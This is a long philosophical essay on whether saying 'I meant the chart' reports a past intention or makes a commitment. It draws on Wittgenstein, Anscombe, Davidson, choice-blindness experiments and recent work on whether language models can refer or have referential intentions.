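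Rakoczy and Behne (2019), in *Commitment sharing as crucial step toward a developmentally plausible speech act theory?*, welcome Geurts's approach because theories like Grice's seem to require speakers to reason about what other people think about the speaker's own thoughts. Young children don't appear to be capable of this, yet they communicate. Green (2019), in *Think twice before paving illocutionary paradise*, objects that Geurts's idea of intentional action is too narrow. If intentions can be simpler than Geurts assumes, young children may be less of a problem for theories like Grice's.

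The two views partly overlap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* gives the example of Barney telling Betty, "I'll feed the cat." He both expresses an intention and takes on a commitment. Saying "I meant the table" could similarly do both, and the dispute would then be about which of the two is basic.

The linguists Michael Haugh and Arnulf Deppermann study when people bring up intentions in their interactions and what they achieve by doing so, such as excusing a remark that caused offence or justifying what they do next. An analyst can describe this use of "I meant" without deciding whether the intention existed beforehand.

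The difference between describing and committing is clearer when a speaker under pressure changes what she says she meant. Suppose Maya meant the table and told Tom so, and he spent an hour narrowing it. When their manager complains that the figures are now unreadable, Maya says, "I meant the chart." If "I meant" describes an earlier intention, she is either lying or misremembering. Nothing she says now can change what she meant, and a private note from that morning with the words "table too wide" would be strong evidence against her.

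If saying "I meant" makes a commitment, Maya is trying to replace one commitment with another. The question is whether she may do that after Tom has acted on her first answer. He can object without knowing anything about her thoughts. Her private note matters much less, because it wasn't part of what she told him.

But a commitment that starts only now doesn't explain the past tense in "I meant." Maya could have said, "Let's shrink the chart instead." By claiming that she meant the chart all along, she also suggests that Tom was wrong to narrow the table. A defender of the commitment view can answer that "I meant" refers to the commitment she made when she first spoke. In that case the phrase is still a claim about the past, but a record of the conversation would be better evidence for it than her memory.

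Speakers can also end up committed to an interpretation they didn't intend if they don't correct it. In another of Schegloff's transcripts, Betty asks her sister Ann, in effect, whether Ann's husband Bud went golfing. Ann thinks the question is about herself and complains that she won't be able to go in a boat for a long time. Betty just sympathises, then asks about Bud as if for the first time. She had meant Bud from the start, but she let Ann's interpretation stand. Schegloff notes that a speaker who does this may appear to endorse the interpretation.

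A longer misunderstanding in the same paper may involve a real change under pressure. In a radio call from the late 1960s, the host and a caller are discussing whether to withdraw from Vietnam, and the host brings up the Korean War for comparison. After the host mentions South Vietnam, the caller asks whether American troops aren't "there" because of the United Nations. The host calls this a "cockeyed idea", and by the end of the call they are nearly shouting. Later in the programme the caller returns with a 1968 almanac that supports him. He says he is talking about Korea, and the host apologises.

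Schegloff takes the caller to have meant Korea from the start. He may be right, but the transcript doesn't rule out that the caller had no particular country in mind, or that he meant Vietnam and changed to Korea after the almanac showed he was right only about Korea. On the commitment view, it may be enough that both men accepted Korea and could end the argument. But what the caller originally meant still matters, because if he meant Vietnam, the host was right to contradict him and owed him no apology.

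On the description view, a chat model's statement "I meant the chart" is false unless something in the model counted as the relevant intention. On the commitment view, the model could use the phrase properly without any such earlier state, if it can take on commitments at all and then sticks to the chart. It would fail this test if it said "the chart" and, two messages later, told the user to narrow the table for the same reason.

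### Models as listeners

In a repair, a chat model may ask what the user meant or explain what its own words meant. When it asks, the user normally has the final say. Skill at asking is little evidence that the model's explanations of its own words report an earlier intention, because a model can notice that "it" might mean the chart or the table just by reading the sentence, whoever wrote it.

Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, studied how listeners respond to ambiguity. They used 100 conversations from a Minecraft building task, in which an "architect" who can see the target structure instructs a "builder" who places coloured blocks. They found points where an expression could refer to more than one thing, gave language models the conversation up to that point, and compared the models' responses with what the human players had done.

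The human players almost never asked about these ambiguities. Often the answer made no difference to the task, as when an architect said "that's perfect" without making clear what "that" was. Builders were more likely to ask about missing details, such as a block's colour or position. But guessing sometimes slowed them down. One builder, told to place blocks on each side of "the previous one", guessed wrong and had to redo the work. At the same point, a model asked which of two places the architect meant.

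The conversations contained 16 ambiguous references to things in the game world. The human players asked no questions about them. Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, asked five. Llama 2, an older and smaller model, asked none by default but three after seeing a worked example of step-by-step reasoning. These numbers are small, and the comparison is uneven because the prompt required the models to ask a question whenever an instruction might be unclear. The results show that models can find ambiguities in a person's instructions when told to look for them, but not how often they would ask on their own.

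Ali, Sieker and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty*, also put models in the listener's role and checked whether they asked for clarification at the right time. The models had to pick which of three grids of coloured squares a person had described. The researchers first made them choose without asking, then told them to ask for clarification if they were uncertain.

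OpenAI's GPT-5-mini asked in 13% of rounds, and it tended to ask in rounds that were harder for it. When it couldn't ask, it picked the right grid in 71% of those rounds, compared with 91% overall. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, asked in 24% of rounds, but in the main sample these were no harder for it than the rest. A smaller Qwen model almost never asked.

One of the researchers then answered all 116 questions from the larger Qwen model. Only 42% were relevant to the task, and others were generic, such as "Could you please clarify which grid you are referring to?" When the model had the answers, its accuracy in these rounds fell from 78% to 74%, although its choices became more consistent. So the model could take part in what looked like repair without understanding the speaker any better.

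Work on third-position repair in question answering tests a model in Zebrach's position. Balaraman, Eshghi and colleagues (2023), in *No that's not what I meant*, built a dataset of exchanges in which a system misinterprets a user's question, answers it, and is corrected by the user. OpenAI's GPT-3 models handled these corrections poorly until the researchers gave them examples from the dataset. This tests whether a model can use a person's clarification, and the person remains the authority on what the question meant. The models in all three studies are well behind the best ones available in late 2026, which may do better.

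A reference game could instead make the model the speaker. The experimenter would assign it a grid to describe and could then check a later claim such as "I meant the third one" against the assignment. But the model could answer correctly by rereading the assignment, so it would have to pick the grid itself, and its description couldn't reveal which one it had picked.

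## Whether people report or reconstruct what they meant

A sceptic who objects that a chat model has only reread its own sentence when it answers "I meant the chart" is assuming that people do something better. Some philosophers deny that speakers find out what they meant by looking back at an inner event, and psychologists have observed people explaining choices they never made. Both points affect how far a person's "I meant" can serve as the standard for a model's.

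### Wittgenstein on "I meant him"

Someone in pain hears a piano tuner at work next door and says, "It'll soon stop." "It" could mean the pain or the tuning. Wittgenstein (1953), in *Philosophical Investigations*, agreed that it matters which one the speaker means, and asked what the difference consists in. He accepted that speakers often attend to what they mean, but attention cannot always make the difference. Someone faking a pain can say that it will get better soon and mean the pain, although there is no pain to attend to. And a speaker whose attention was split between the pain and the noise does not normally have to ask herself which she meant.

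The example comes from a series of remarks on how people remember earlier wishes, feelings and intentions. Ahmed (2010) notes in *Remembering intentions* that the series also covers how people remember what they meant by an earlier word. It begins with a speaker who is interrupted and, when asked later, still knows what she was going to say. Wittgenstein denied that she must already have thought the rest of the sentence. She may remember a few details, such as opening her mouth to speak, but they don't add up to the intention. He compared these details to a hand, a bit of a face and a hat visible in an otherwise dark picture. She still seems to know for certain what the whole picture shows.

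He also denied that she interprets these details. If she did, she would consider several ways of finishing the sentence and choose one. In his view, she simply remembers what she was going to say.

A closer look at Maya's memory wouldn't show what she meant. Wittgenstein imagined discovering that a particular tickle accompanied each of his intentions, and saw no justification for calling the tickle the intention. Words spoken at the time don't prove what someone intended either, because a person who says "Now I'm going to deceive him" may not mean it seriously. Likewise, if the words "the table" went through Maya's mind as she said "it", they may have expressed what she meant, or she may just have been reading the label on the slide.

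Wittgenstein looked to the wider circumstances of a remark, rather than an inner event, to explain what the speaker meant. He compared a mental picture of the person someone meant to an illustration to a story, from which anyone who doesn't know the story can learn little. "I meant the piano-tuning" also implies that the speaker would have given a particular answer if asked at the time. He pointed out that this conditional is still a claim about the past. He asked whether the speaker is stating a connection that already existed or making one, and replied, "Can't I say both?"

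Wittgenstein called a speaker's statement of what she meant a reaction, through which she tells the hearer something about herself that goes beyond what happened at the time. On this view, she isn't describing something she observed or working it out from evidence. Her statement can still be false, as in one of his cases, where a speaker means her pain but tells a questioner that she meant the noise in the next room.

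These remarks count against the idea that a speaker reports what she meant by inspecting a memory and describing what she finds. They don't rule out that a brain state she never experiences made her use "it" for the tuning and now makes her answer "the tuning". Her answer would then be a report in the sense that matters for a chat model, because that test concerns what the answer depends on, not how she arrives at it.

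The conditional could be true even if Maya had neither object in mind, because a question from Tom at that moment might have prompted her to choose the table. To rule this out, Tom would need to know that she would have given the same answer however he put the question. Experimenters can check this far more easily with a model than with a person.

A teacher explaining a number series can mean the pupil to write a certain number at the hundredth place without having thought about that place. Saul Kripke built a sceptical challenge on such cases in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose a woman who has never added numbers as large as 57 works out that 68 plus 57 is 125, and says this accords with what she has always meant by "plus". The sceptic suggests that she used to mean "quus", which gives the same result as plus when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives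 5. Her past answers fit both rules. The sceptic can reinterpret any instructions she gave herself, because they consist of further signs, and argues that her habits of calculation can't settle the question because they include habits of making mistakes. The sceptic concludes that no fact about her past made it true that she meant plus. Crispin Wright replied in 1984 that the sceptic assumes, without argument, that she must infer what she meant from other facts, whereas people ordinarily know their intentions without inferring them. Wright's reply doesn't explain how they know. But the sceptic's argument, if it worked, would undermine claims about what a speaker meant by "table" as much as by "it", whether the speaker was a person or a model, so it gives no reason to trust one kind of speaker over the other.

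### Knowing without looking

Elizabeth Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, described the knowledge that Wright's reply takes for granted. She began with the body's position, which people usually know "without observation". They can tell whether their knee is bent without relying on a tingle or anything else to show them. Anscombe still counted this as knowledge, because a person can be wrong about it. *Anscombe and Wittgenstein on Knowledge ‘without Observation’* (Teichman, 2022) traces the idea to the late notes of Wittgenstein, who taught Anscombe and whose work she translated.

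She extended the idea to what people do intentionally, since they can say what they are doing without looking. Speaks (2009) discusses an apparent counterexample in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*. A man who tries to make ten carbon copies at once may be doing so intentionally, but he can't tell whether he is succeeding until he checks. Similarly, Maya can know without observation that she is trying to direct Tom to the table, but she has to watch him to find out whether the word "it" has directed him there.

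Anscombe compared a shopper who carries a list with a detective who follows the shopper and lists what goes into the basket. Thompson (1998) explains in *Intention* that if either list doesn't match the basket, the detective changes the list, while the shopper changes what is in the basket. Maya's clarification can work either way. When Tom starts to shrink the chart and she says "No, I meant the table", she keeps her intention as it was and corrects the words that failed to convey it. If she has forgotten what she meant and infers from the slide that it must have been the table, she is more like the detective, though she is drawing a conclusion about herself.

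The past tense in "I meant" weakens Maya's claim. Teichman observes that a question about why someone did something involves memory, unlike a question about what she is doing now. Maya can therefore know what she means as she speaks and be wrong the next day about what she meant.

Anscombe also asked whether people can settle what they intended just by stating it. Her example is a man who knowingly pumps poisoned water into a house and says he was only doing his job. If pumping is not his job, his answer is false, however firmly he gives it. So a speaker can have a special right to say what she meant, even though other people can sometimes show that she is wrong.

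Maya needs no evidence for her answer, but that doesn't explain why Tom should believe it. In *First Person Authority*, Davidson (1984) made this point against philosophers who followed Wittgenstein. Claims made without evidence are not generally more reliable than claims based on evidence. Appealing to introspection doesn't solve the problem, because it leaves open why people see more clearly into their own minds than into someone else's.

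Davidson's own explanation starts with a speaker who says "Wagner died happy." Suppose that she and her hearer both know that she holds this sentence true and that she knows what it meant on this occasion. She then knows what belief the sentence expressed, but the hearer may not, because he may have misunderstood the words. Davidson still had to show why people should presume that a speaker knows what her own words mean.

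He imagined two people who share no language trying to communicate. The hearer has only the speaker's sounds, her behaviour and their surroundings to go on. All the speaker can do to be understood is use the same sounds for the same things. If the hearer can interpret her at all, her words generally mean what she intends them to mean. It makes no sense to suppose that she gets them wrong most of the time, because there is no other community whose language she could be misusing. Anyone who interprets a speaker therefore has to presume that she usually knows what she means.

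This gives Maya's clarification an authority that a colleague's guess lacks, and it doesn't require her to inspect anything. But the presumption covers her words in general and can't show that she is right about one pronoun. Davidson accepted that speakers are sometimes wrong about what their own words mean, and he thought they lack the special authority about the past that they have about the present. He also held that a speaker explaining her utterance of "Wagner died happy" can't do better than to say that it is true if and only if Wagner died happy. Maya could likewise tell Tom that her remark was true if and only if it was too wide, and he would still have to ask what she meant by that "it".

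### What speakers do when they hear the wrong word

Psychologists disagree about how much of a message speakers have settled before they speak. In comparator models, speakers start with a clear message and check their words against it. In inferential models, they often start with only an approximate idea and listen to themselves partly to learn what they have said. Lind, Hall and colleagues (2014), in *Speakers’ acceptance of Real-Time Speech Exchange indicates that we use auditory feedback*, tested these models by making people hear, in their own voice, a word they had not said.

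The researchers analysed results from 78 Swedish speakers who took a Stroop test, in which colour names appear in letters of various colours and participants have to name the colour of the letters. Participants wore headsets that muffled outside sound and played back their own voices. The experimenter secretly recorded each participant saying "grå" (grey) or "grön" (green). When the participant later said one of these words, the equipment blocked it and played the recording of the other. The screen then showed the question "What did you say?" The researchers planned four such swaps per participant in a test of 250 words, and asked the same question after four unaltered trials. Participants nearly always repeated what they had said on the unaltered trials.

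The researchers analyzed 155 swaps, excluding any that came after a participant had noticed one. When the timing was nearly perfect, participants noticed 32% of the swaps, and hardly any with certainty. With worse timing, they noticed 56%. These figures may understate how observant people are, because a participant who never noticed anything could contribute four swaps, while one who noticed the first contributed only that one.

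That left 91 swaps that participants did not notice, and in 85% of them they took the inserted word for their own. In 35 cases, they answered the question with the inserted word. In 15, they corrected themselves unprompted, for instance by saying "I mean grey." In another 27, they answered with the word they had really said, but said in an interview afterwards that they had thought they were correcting a mistake. The remaining 14 cases were unclear.

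Lind and colleagues conclude that speakers work out what they mean partly from hearing themselves talk, but their results support a narrower claim. The question on the screen was about what participants had said, and those who answered "green" were wrong about a word. Someone who says "I mean grey" thinks the wrong word came out but still knows which colour she was trying to name. In 42 of the 91 cases, participants gave the right colour despite believing that they had said the wrong one. They may have remembered their intention, or they may have pictured the coloured letters again and worked out the right answer a second time.

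The swap was also easier to accept because the two Swedish words sound alike and the inserted word was always the one the letters spelled, which is the mistake people expect to make in a Stroop test. The researchers agree that someone who had just named a picture of a cat would not believe they had said "mat". They expect people to accept swaps in ordinary conversation, where there is no single correct thing to say, but did not test this. Their inferential model also allows for speakers who plan in detail, so it is compatible with Maya having the table firmly in mind.

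Other evidence suggests that speakers check their words against an intended meaning before they hear themselves say them. *Self-, other-, and joint monitoring using forward models* gives the psycholinguist Willem Levelt's example of a speaker who, describing a route through a coloured network, says "to the ye- to the orange node". Levelt's explanation is that the speaker had prepared the word "yellow", noticed that it didn't fit, and broke off. In an experiment by Michael Motley and colleagues, participants read aloud word pairs such as "tool-kits", which becomes rude if the first consonants are swapped, after practice that encouraged them to make such swaps. Those who avoided the rude slip still showed a skin response associated with emotional arousal, as if they had caught it before saying it.

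### Explaining a choice one did not make

Some of the same researchers had earlier studied what they call choice blindness. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead, then asked the participant to explain the choice. Participants noticed only about a quarter of these swaps, counting those who mentioned a suspicion afterwards. In the other cases, they explained a choice they had not made. One participant mentioned liking earrings, although the woman they had originally picked wore none.

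A 2012 study by Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg is closer to the case of clarifying a text. Participants marked on a questionnaire how far they agreed with various moral statements. The researchers then used a trick with the paper to reverse two of the statements while leaving the marks in place. When asked to discuss their answers, 69% of participants missed at least one of the changes, and many argued for the opposite of what they had endorsed a few minutes before. They were in much the same position as a chat model when a developer has written its earlier turn, and they took the altered record for their own and made sense of it.

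Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment with faces in 2013, but guided some participants through a careful description of how they had made their choice. These participants noticed 80% of the swaps. So with this guidance, people who would otherwise have defended the wrong photograph could often recover their real choice. Their usual explanations were reconstructions even though better information was available to them.

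Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made the best-known case for such reconstruction in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row and said which was best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

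In another of their studies, students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Learning pairs like this roughly doubled the chance that they would give the related answer, in this case "Tide". But they explained the answer by saying, for example, that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mother used it.

These students were probably wrong about why "Tide" came to mind, but not about which detergent they meant. Nisbett and Wilson similarly denied that people have direct access to the processes behind their judgements, but accepted that people know more than an observer does about what they are attending to and what they plan. Maya's intention to talk about the table is one of her plans. If she also tells Tom that she mentioned the table because its columns were untidy, she may be making up the reason and still be right that she meant the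 table.

Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that such studies require participants to know things they can't observe. A shopper who sees one row of stockings once, for example, can't see how the order affects other people's choices. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people can accurately report thoughts still in short-term memory, but often infer an answer when asked about their reasons later. On their account, Tom is more likely to get a report from Maya if he asks right after she speaks than if he asks an hour later.

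### What a wrong clarification shows

In the experiments with faces, the researchers knew that an explanation was wrong because they had seen which photograph the participant picked. The explanation could be wrong only because the participant had made a real choice. The same holds for Maya. Suppose she was looking at the table and had just complained about its width, but an hour later she tells Tom that she meant the chart. She is wrong because she did mean the table. Her mistake shows that her answer did not depend on that intention in the way a report would, but it is no evidence that she never had the intention.

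It is harder to say how many human clarifications are reconstructions. None of these experiments asked people what they had been referring to with an ambiguous word, and for most such words there is no record to check the answer against. People often seem to infer their reasons for a choice, but an answer that a speaker gives within seconds, about an object she was looking at, is much more likely to be a report. So is the press officer's immediate "I mean on the roads". Grice's philosopher, who has to explain an unclear passage in an old work, may have little except the text to go on. In many everyday clarifications, the speaker probably remembers part of what she meant and infers the rest from her own words.

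Even a partly reconstructed answer can depend on the earlier intention. If Maya had meant the chart, she would usually have said "the chart" when Tom asked, whereas a colleague who read the same sentence would have given the same answer whatever she had meant. It would be unreasonable to hold a chat model to a stricter standard, such as never being wrong or pointing to an inner event that people can't find in themselves either. But a fluent and plausible answer is not enough to meet the standard, since people in the choice-blindness experiments gave such answers when explaining why they had chosen a photograph they had actually turned down.

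## Whether a language model can have an intention to refer

A model that says "I meant the chart" can be reporting an earlier intention only if it had one. According to most theories of reference, a human speaker's intention helps determine whether their words refer to the chart or the table. Philosophers disagree about whether a language model can have such an intention, and about whether its words need one to refer to anything.

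Matthew Stone and Una Stojnić, in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, reduce the disagreement to three claims that can't all be true:

- Chatbots produce meaningful sentences.
- A sentence is meaningful only if whoever produced it had an intention to communicate.
- Chatbots have no intentions to communicate.

Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye conclude in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that chatbots' sentences have no meaning. Stone and Stojnić deny that meaning requires intentions. Other philosophers think chatbots may have intentions.

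### Without an intention, no fact about "she"

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that language models' outputs have no literal meaning. On their view, words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has the right kind of intentions, and language models can't have them.

The "bat" example supports the first premise. Suppose Sita sees a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window, mistakes it for an animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is, so they assume she is talking about the equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that Sita said something false. If so, her intention determines what she said, even though all her hearers naturally understand her differently.

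A speaker can also rely on someone else's intention. If Sita overhears the sentence without knowing which kind of bat the speaker meant, she can still report that someone said a bat was stuck in the window. Her words then mean whatever the first speaker intended. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think people rarely use ambiguous words this way.

Pronouns raise the same problem. In "Sita told David a joke. He laughed uncontrollably," "he" probably refers to David, but it could refer to a man the speaker is pointing at. A chatbot can't point, so perhaps its pronouns always refer back to something in the text. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that this restriction would still not settle who is meant in "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." (This Maya has nothing to do with the slide.) Most readers would assume that Maya was wearing the glasses. But if Sita needs her red glasses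 to recognise people at a distance, "she" more naturally refers to Sita. Maya could even be wearing Sita's glasses. All these readings refer back to the two names. If a model wrote the sentence without an intention, they say, there would be no fact about what it had said.

The sentence about the slide has the same structure. "It" can refer to the chart or the table, and on this view nothing about the model determines which. The user's question about "it" then has no correct answer, and the reply "I meant the chart" is also a string of words without a meaning.

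Hattiangadi and Schoubye say chatbots are still useful because readers supply the meaning themselves, by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the text. If a user asks whether any mammals can fly and the chatbot replies that a bat can, the user takes "bat" to mean the animal, because that reading answers the question and is more likely to teach the user something true. On their account, the other reading would be unhelpful but not a misunderstanding, because the chatbot's text has no meaning of its own.

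### Whether internal states could count as intentions

The second premise is more open to challenge. Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow implicit intentions, which require no conscious plan and are connections between an inner representation and what the speaker does. For example, if a thought involving Sita's concept of the animal leads her to say "bat", she intends to refer to the animal.

They give several reasons why models lack even these. One is that a model represents the letters "bat" with the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about, but this is true only of the initial vector, which later layers revise to fit the context. In a 2019 study of Google's BERT model, cited by Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Andy Coenen and colleagues found that the vectors for an ambiguous word formed a separate cluster for each of its senses. A state that separates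 two readings and affects what the model writes next meets much of the definition of an implicit intention.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that such a state still has no meaning. Training only teaches a model to predict tokens, and the same type of network can learn from protein structures or brain scans. They also imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but whose words mean very different things. If its texts had the same statistical patterns as English ones, a model trained on them would probably learn the same weights and produce the same outputs, so the meanings of the words would have made no difference to the model.

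This thought experiment is a much weaker objection when the word is a pronoun. Suppose that in the other language "chart" means lamp and "table" means carpet. If the model's state connects "it" with the words "the chart", that connection holds in both languages. "It" then refers to the chart in English and to the lamp in the other language. The model only has to choose between two earlier phrases, and it can make the same choice whatever those phrases mean. So a model might be unable to give "the chart" its meaning but still have a state that links "it" to those words. Experiments can look for such a link, but showing that the link is an intention would take a further argument.

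Random sampling is another of their reasons. When Sita gives someone directions to New York University, she can word them in several ways, but each wording expresses what she believes about the route. A model can give inconsistent answers to the same question because its tokens are drawn at random. This is good evidence that not every answer expresses a message that was complete beforehand. The model could still settle on a referent while writing, because each new state depends on the tokens already drawn.

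### Meaning without intentions

Stone and Stojnić think intentions are the wrong standard even for people. In one of their examples, a doctor wants Mary, the patient in Room 9, to have her medication at six o'clock. He looks at his watch, points at the room and says, "She should receive her medication in two hours." But Mary has swapped rooms with Jane, and the watch stopped an hour ago. The nurse gives Jane the medication at the wrong time and can fairly claim to have followed instructions. Stone and Stojnić conclude that the public meaning of the doctor's words differed from what he intended.

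Stone and Stojnić then ask what makes a sound or a string of letters one word and not another. "Racket" is two words. The one for sports equipment goes back through French to Arabic, while the one for a noise began in Middle English as an imitation of the sound. The traditional answer is that the speaker's intention determines which one she has used. Stone and Stojnić object that people use words they don't intend. A speaker who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "rats" by mistake, has said something false about rats.

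Their alternative comes from psychological models of speech. A concept activates several related entries in the speaker's mental dictionary, and the most active entry shapes the sounds. On their view, the selected entry determines the word, and the entry's history connects it to earlier uses of that word, whether or not the speaker intends this.

Stone and Stojnić argue that language models select words too. Training pushes the vectors for "racket" in one direction near words such as "tennis" and "serve", and in another near "din" and "banging". The resulting states influence what the model writes. They compare a chatbot to a chess program, whose moves count as chess moves although the program doesn't intend to follow the rules.

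This account doesn't carry over directly to pronouns. English has one entry for "it", whether the word refers to a chart or a table. Word selection can explain why the model outputs "it", but not which object "it" refers to.

For pronouns, Stone and Stojnić rely on the prominence rules they developed with Ernie Lepore. As with the advice about the slide, the rules determine what a pronoun refers to only once the sentence has a particular structure. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him," "him" refers to Phil if Liz was reacting to what Phil did, but to Stanley if the sentence compares two things that happened to Stanley. A human speaker's intention could determine which structure applies, but Stone and Stojnić don't explain what determines it for a chatbot.

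Stone and Stojnić's account of words suggests a possible answer. A speaker has used whichever "racket" played a part in producing her utterance, and a sentence could likewise have whichever structure played a part in producing it. If the model wrote "it is too wide" because its internal states represented the second half of its advice as the reason for moving the chart, "it" would refer to the chart. This would require the right internal state but not an intention, and the state could also be evenly balanced between the two structures. The studies they cite are about the senses of words, so those studies don't show whether models have such states.

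If the rules are strict, a later clarification does little to determine what the pronoun referred to. Stone and Stojnić discuss a sentence from the linguist Andrew Kehler: "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." People tend to hear "her" as a mistaken reference to Reagan, and according to Stone and Stojnić, they still do even if the speaker immediately explains that she meant Thatcher. By the same reasoning, a model couldn't make "it" refer to the table by saying so afterwards.

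But "I meant the chart" is a claim about the speaker as well as the pronoun. Stone and Stojnić set aside whether a chatbot itself means anything, which they call a harder and perhaps more interesting question. A user could therefore apply their theory to find what "it" referred to without showing that the model meant to refer to that thing.

### How a name can inherit its referent

The case for reference without intentions is strongest for names. It draws largely on externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's mind. Mandelkern and Linzen imagine a student, Luke, who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which wrongly credits him with Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. If Luke repeats this in a text message, he says something false about Peano, whereas ants that happened to trace the same sentence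 in the sand would say nothing. Luke can refer to Peano because he got the name from people whose use of it goes back to Peano.

A language model also gets its names from people. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the words in its training text are more than shapes, because they have a history of referring to things. A model could therefore refer to Peano despite knowing almost nothing about him and having no contact with the world beyond text.

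Kripke added a condition that may exclude models. Someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. A man who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark doesn't meet this condition. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model can have this undemanding kind of intention. Koch argues in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* that it doesn't need one. He thinks the condition is meant to keep later uses of a name continuous with earlier ones, and that a model's design does this instead, because developers build models to use names as people use them in the training text.

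In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, Green doubts that models use words exactly as people do. For example, people can call a beach ball red because they see it, while a language model may have no perception. Green prefers an argument based on J. L. Austin's idea of a phatic act, which is uttering words with sensitivity to their grammar. Green could say "Mbwa anabweka", Swahili for "the dog barks", knowing which word is the noun and which is the verb but not what either means. The words would still have their Swahili meanings. Since models are good at grammar, Green concludes that the words they produce also have their usual meanings.

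In *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, Koch replies that phatic acts require an intention. An English speaker whose cough sounds like "go" hasn't said the word, because she didn't intend to. He also points out that people can refer to someone by name without being able to recognise that person. Koch is right that reference to Peano doesn't require perception. But the cough is a weak objection to Green, because grammar doesn't influence a cough as it does a model's writing.

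Koch also goes too far when he says that a model's design rules out departures from established use. A user can tell a chatbot that her aardvark's name is Napoleon, and the chatbot can then use the name for the aardvark. This exception doesn't affect ordinary names. In Stone and Stojnić's example, a chatbot writes "Madrid is the capital of Spain". People have long used "Madrid" for the Spanish city, so on any of these accounts the word can refer to that city without a new intention.

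The pronoun "it" has no comparable history. People have used the word for countless things, so a model learns from them how to use the pronoun, but not what it refers to on a particular slide. Nobody had used this "it" for the chart before the model wrote its advice. Even if the model's words "the chart" and "the table" inherit their meanings from earlier human use, it may still be undetermined whether "it" refers to the chart or the table.

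Names that several people share are an intermediate case. Hattiangadi and Schoubye consider the proposal that a name in a model's output refers to the main source of the training information about it. If that source for "Muhammad" were a famous boxer, a chatbot that told another Muhammad his credit score would be referring to the boxer. Green discusses "Aristotle", which could be the ancient philosopher or the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis. Mentioning the four causes makes the philosopher more likely, and mentioning Jackie Onassis makes the magnate more likely. If the context doesn't help, Green accepts that there may be no fact about which man the name refers to. He doesn't think this counts against his theory, because people are sometimes ambiguous without realising it.

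Mandelkern and Linzen are more optimistic about settling an ambiguity without appealing to intentions. In "Kim won't eat the kiwi", "kiwi" could refer to the fruit or the bird. An observer with access to the model's states could check which cluster the vector for "kiwi" belongs to, or whether the model now gives a higher probability to the names of other birds. The observer could also look for clues in the surrounding sentences.

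Experimenters could adapt these checks to "it" by comparing the model's state at the end of the ambiguous advice with its states after similar sentences that clearly say the chart, or the table, is too wide. A strong resemblance to one group would suggest that the state favoured that object. If the state resembled both groups equally, they would have no reason to think that it had selected either.

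Like Koch, Mandelkern and Linzen restrict their argument to what a model's words refer to. Koch briefly considers what this implies for the model as a speaker: either it doesn't refer to anything itself, or it always refers to whatever its words refer to. He has some sympathy for the second option but doesn't defend it. On that option, a model, unlike a human speaker, could never mean the table while its words referred to the chart. And if the words didn't settle what "it" referred to, the model wouldn't have meant either object.

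### New names and borrowed intentions

Models can also produce names that no person has used. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for them and describe them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the eighteenth century, criticised the French monarchy in a famous pamphlet, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. They think the name plausibly refers to Robespierre. They also propose asking a model to draw a picture with keyboard characters and name its parts, none of which existed before the model drew them.

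These names are a problem for the idea that a model's text has meaning in the way a photocopy does. Lederman and Mahowald defend this idea for most of what models write. Individual words get their meanings from human writing, and the model can combine them into intelligible new sentences because it learned from intelligible text. But "Marion Starlight" has no human original from which to inherit a referent. If models have no intentions, the name may need someone else's intentions in order to refer to anything.

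The intention might come from the model's creators. A thermometer can represent a temperature that nobody has ever thought about, because its makers intended it to work that way. Lederman and Mahowald object that two teams could create the same model, one to measure the probability of sentences and the other to use as a chatbot. It would be odd if the new names had a meaning only in the second case. Stone and Stojnić add that designers don't decide what a chatbot's phrases should refer to. When ChatGPT wrote "those pieces" in a conversation about a writer's essays, no designer had chosen that phrase to refer to them. Designers may intend a chatbot's words to have their normal meanings, but "it" has its normal meaning whether it refers to the chart or the table.

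The user's intentions might help settle the referent if the user wants the invented name to refer to whoever fits the description. But suppose a machine sends random prompts to the model and happens to produce this one. Lederman and Mahowald think "Marion Starlight" would still refer to Robespierre, even though no user intended anything. In the slide example, the user's intentions don't settle the referent, because the user was asking for advice and had no view about which object was too wide.

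Lederman and Mahowald think that people who deny that models have intentions would do best to appeal to the reader to explain how a model's words have meaning. But this may count too many things as meaningful. They imagine a frog that evolved to croak only on nights before rain, with a croak that sounds like the word "rain". A listener could use the croak to predict the weather, but the frog wouldn't be speaking English.

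Green also suggests that, for many purposes, the human reader can settle what a model's sentence means. "The metal is not warm enough" means one thing if someone is keeping a plate of food warm and another if they are working iron. People normally settle which is meant through their goals, and Green doesn't expect a model to do the same. In the slide example, the user could then settle what "it" referred to, and two users could reach different answers.

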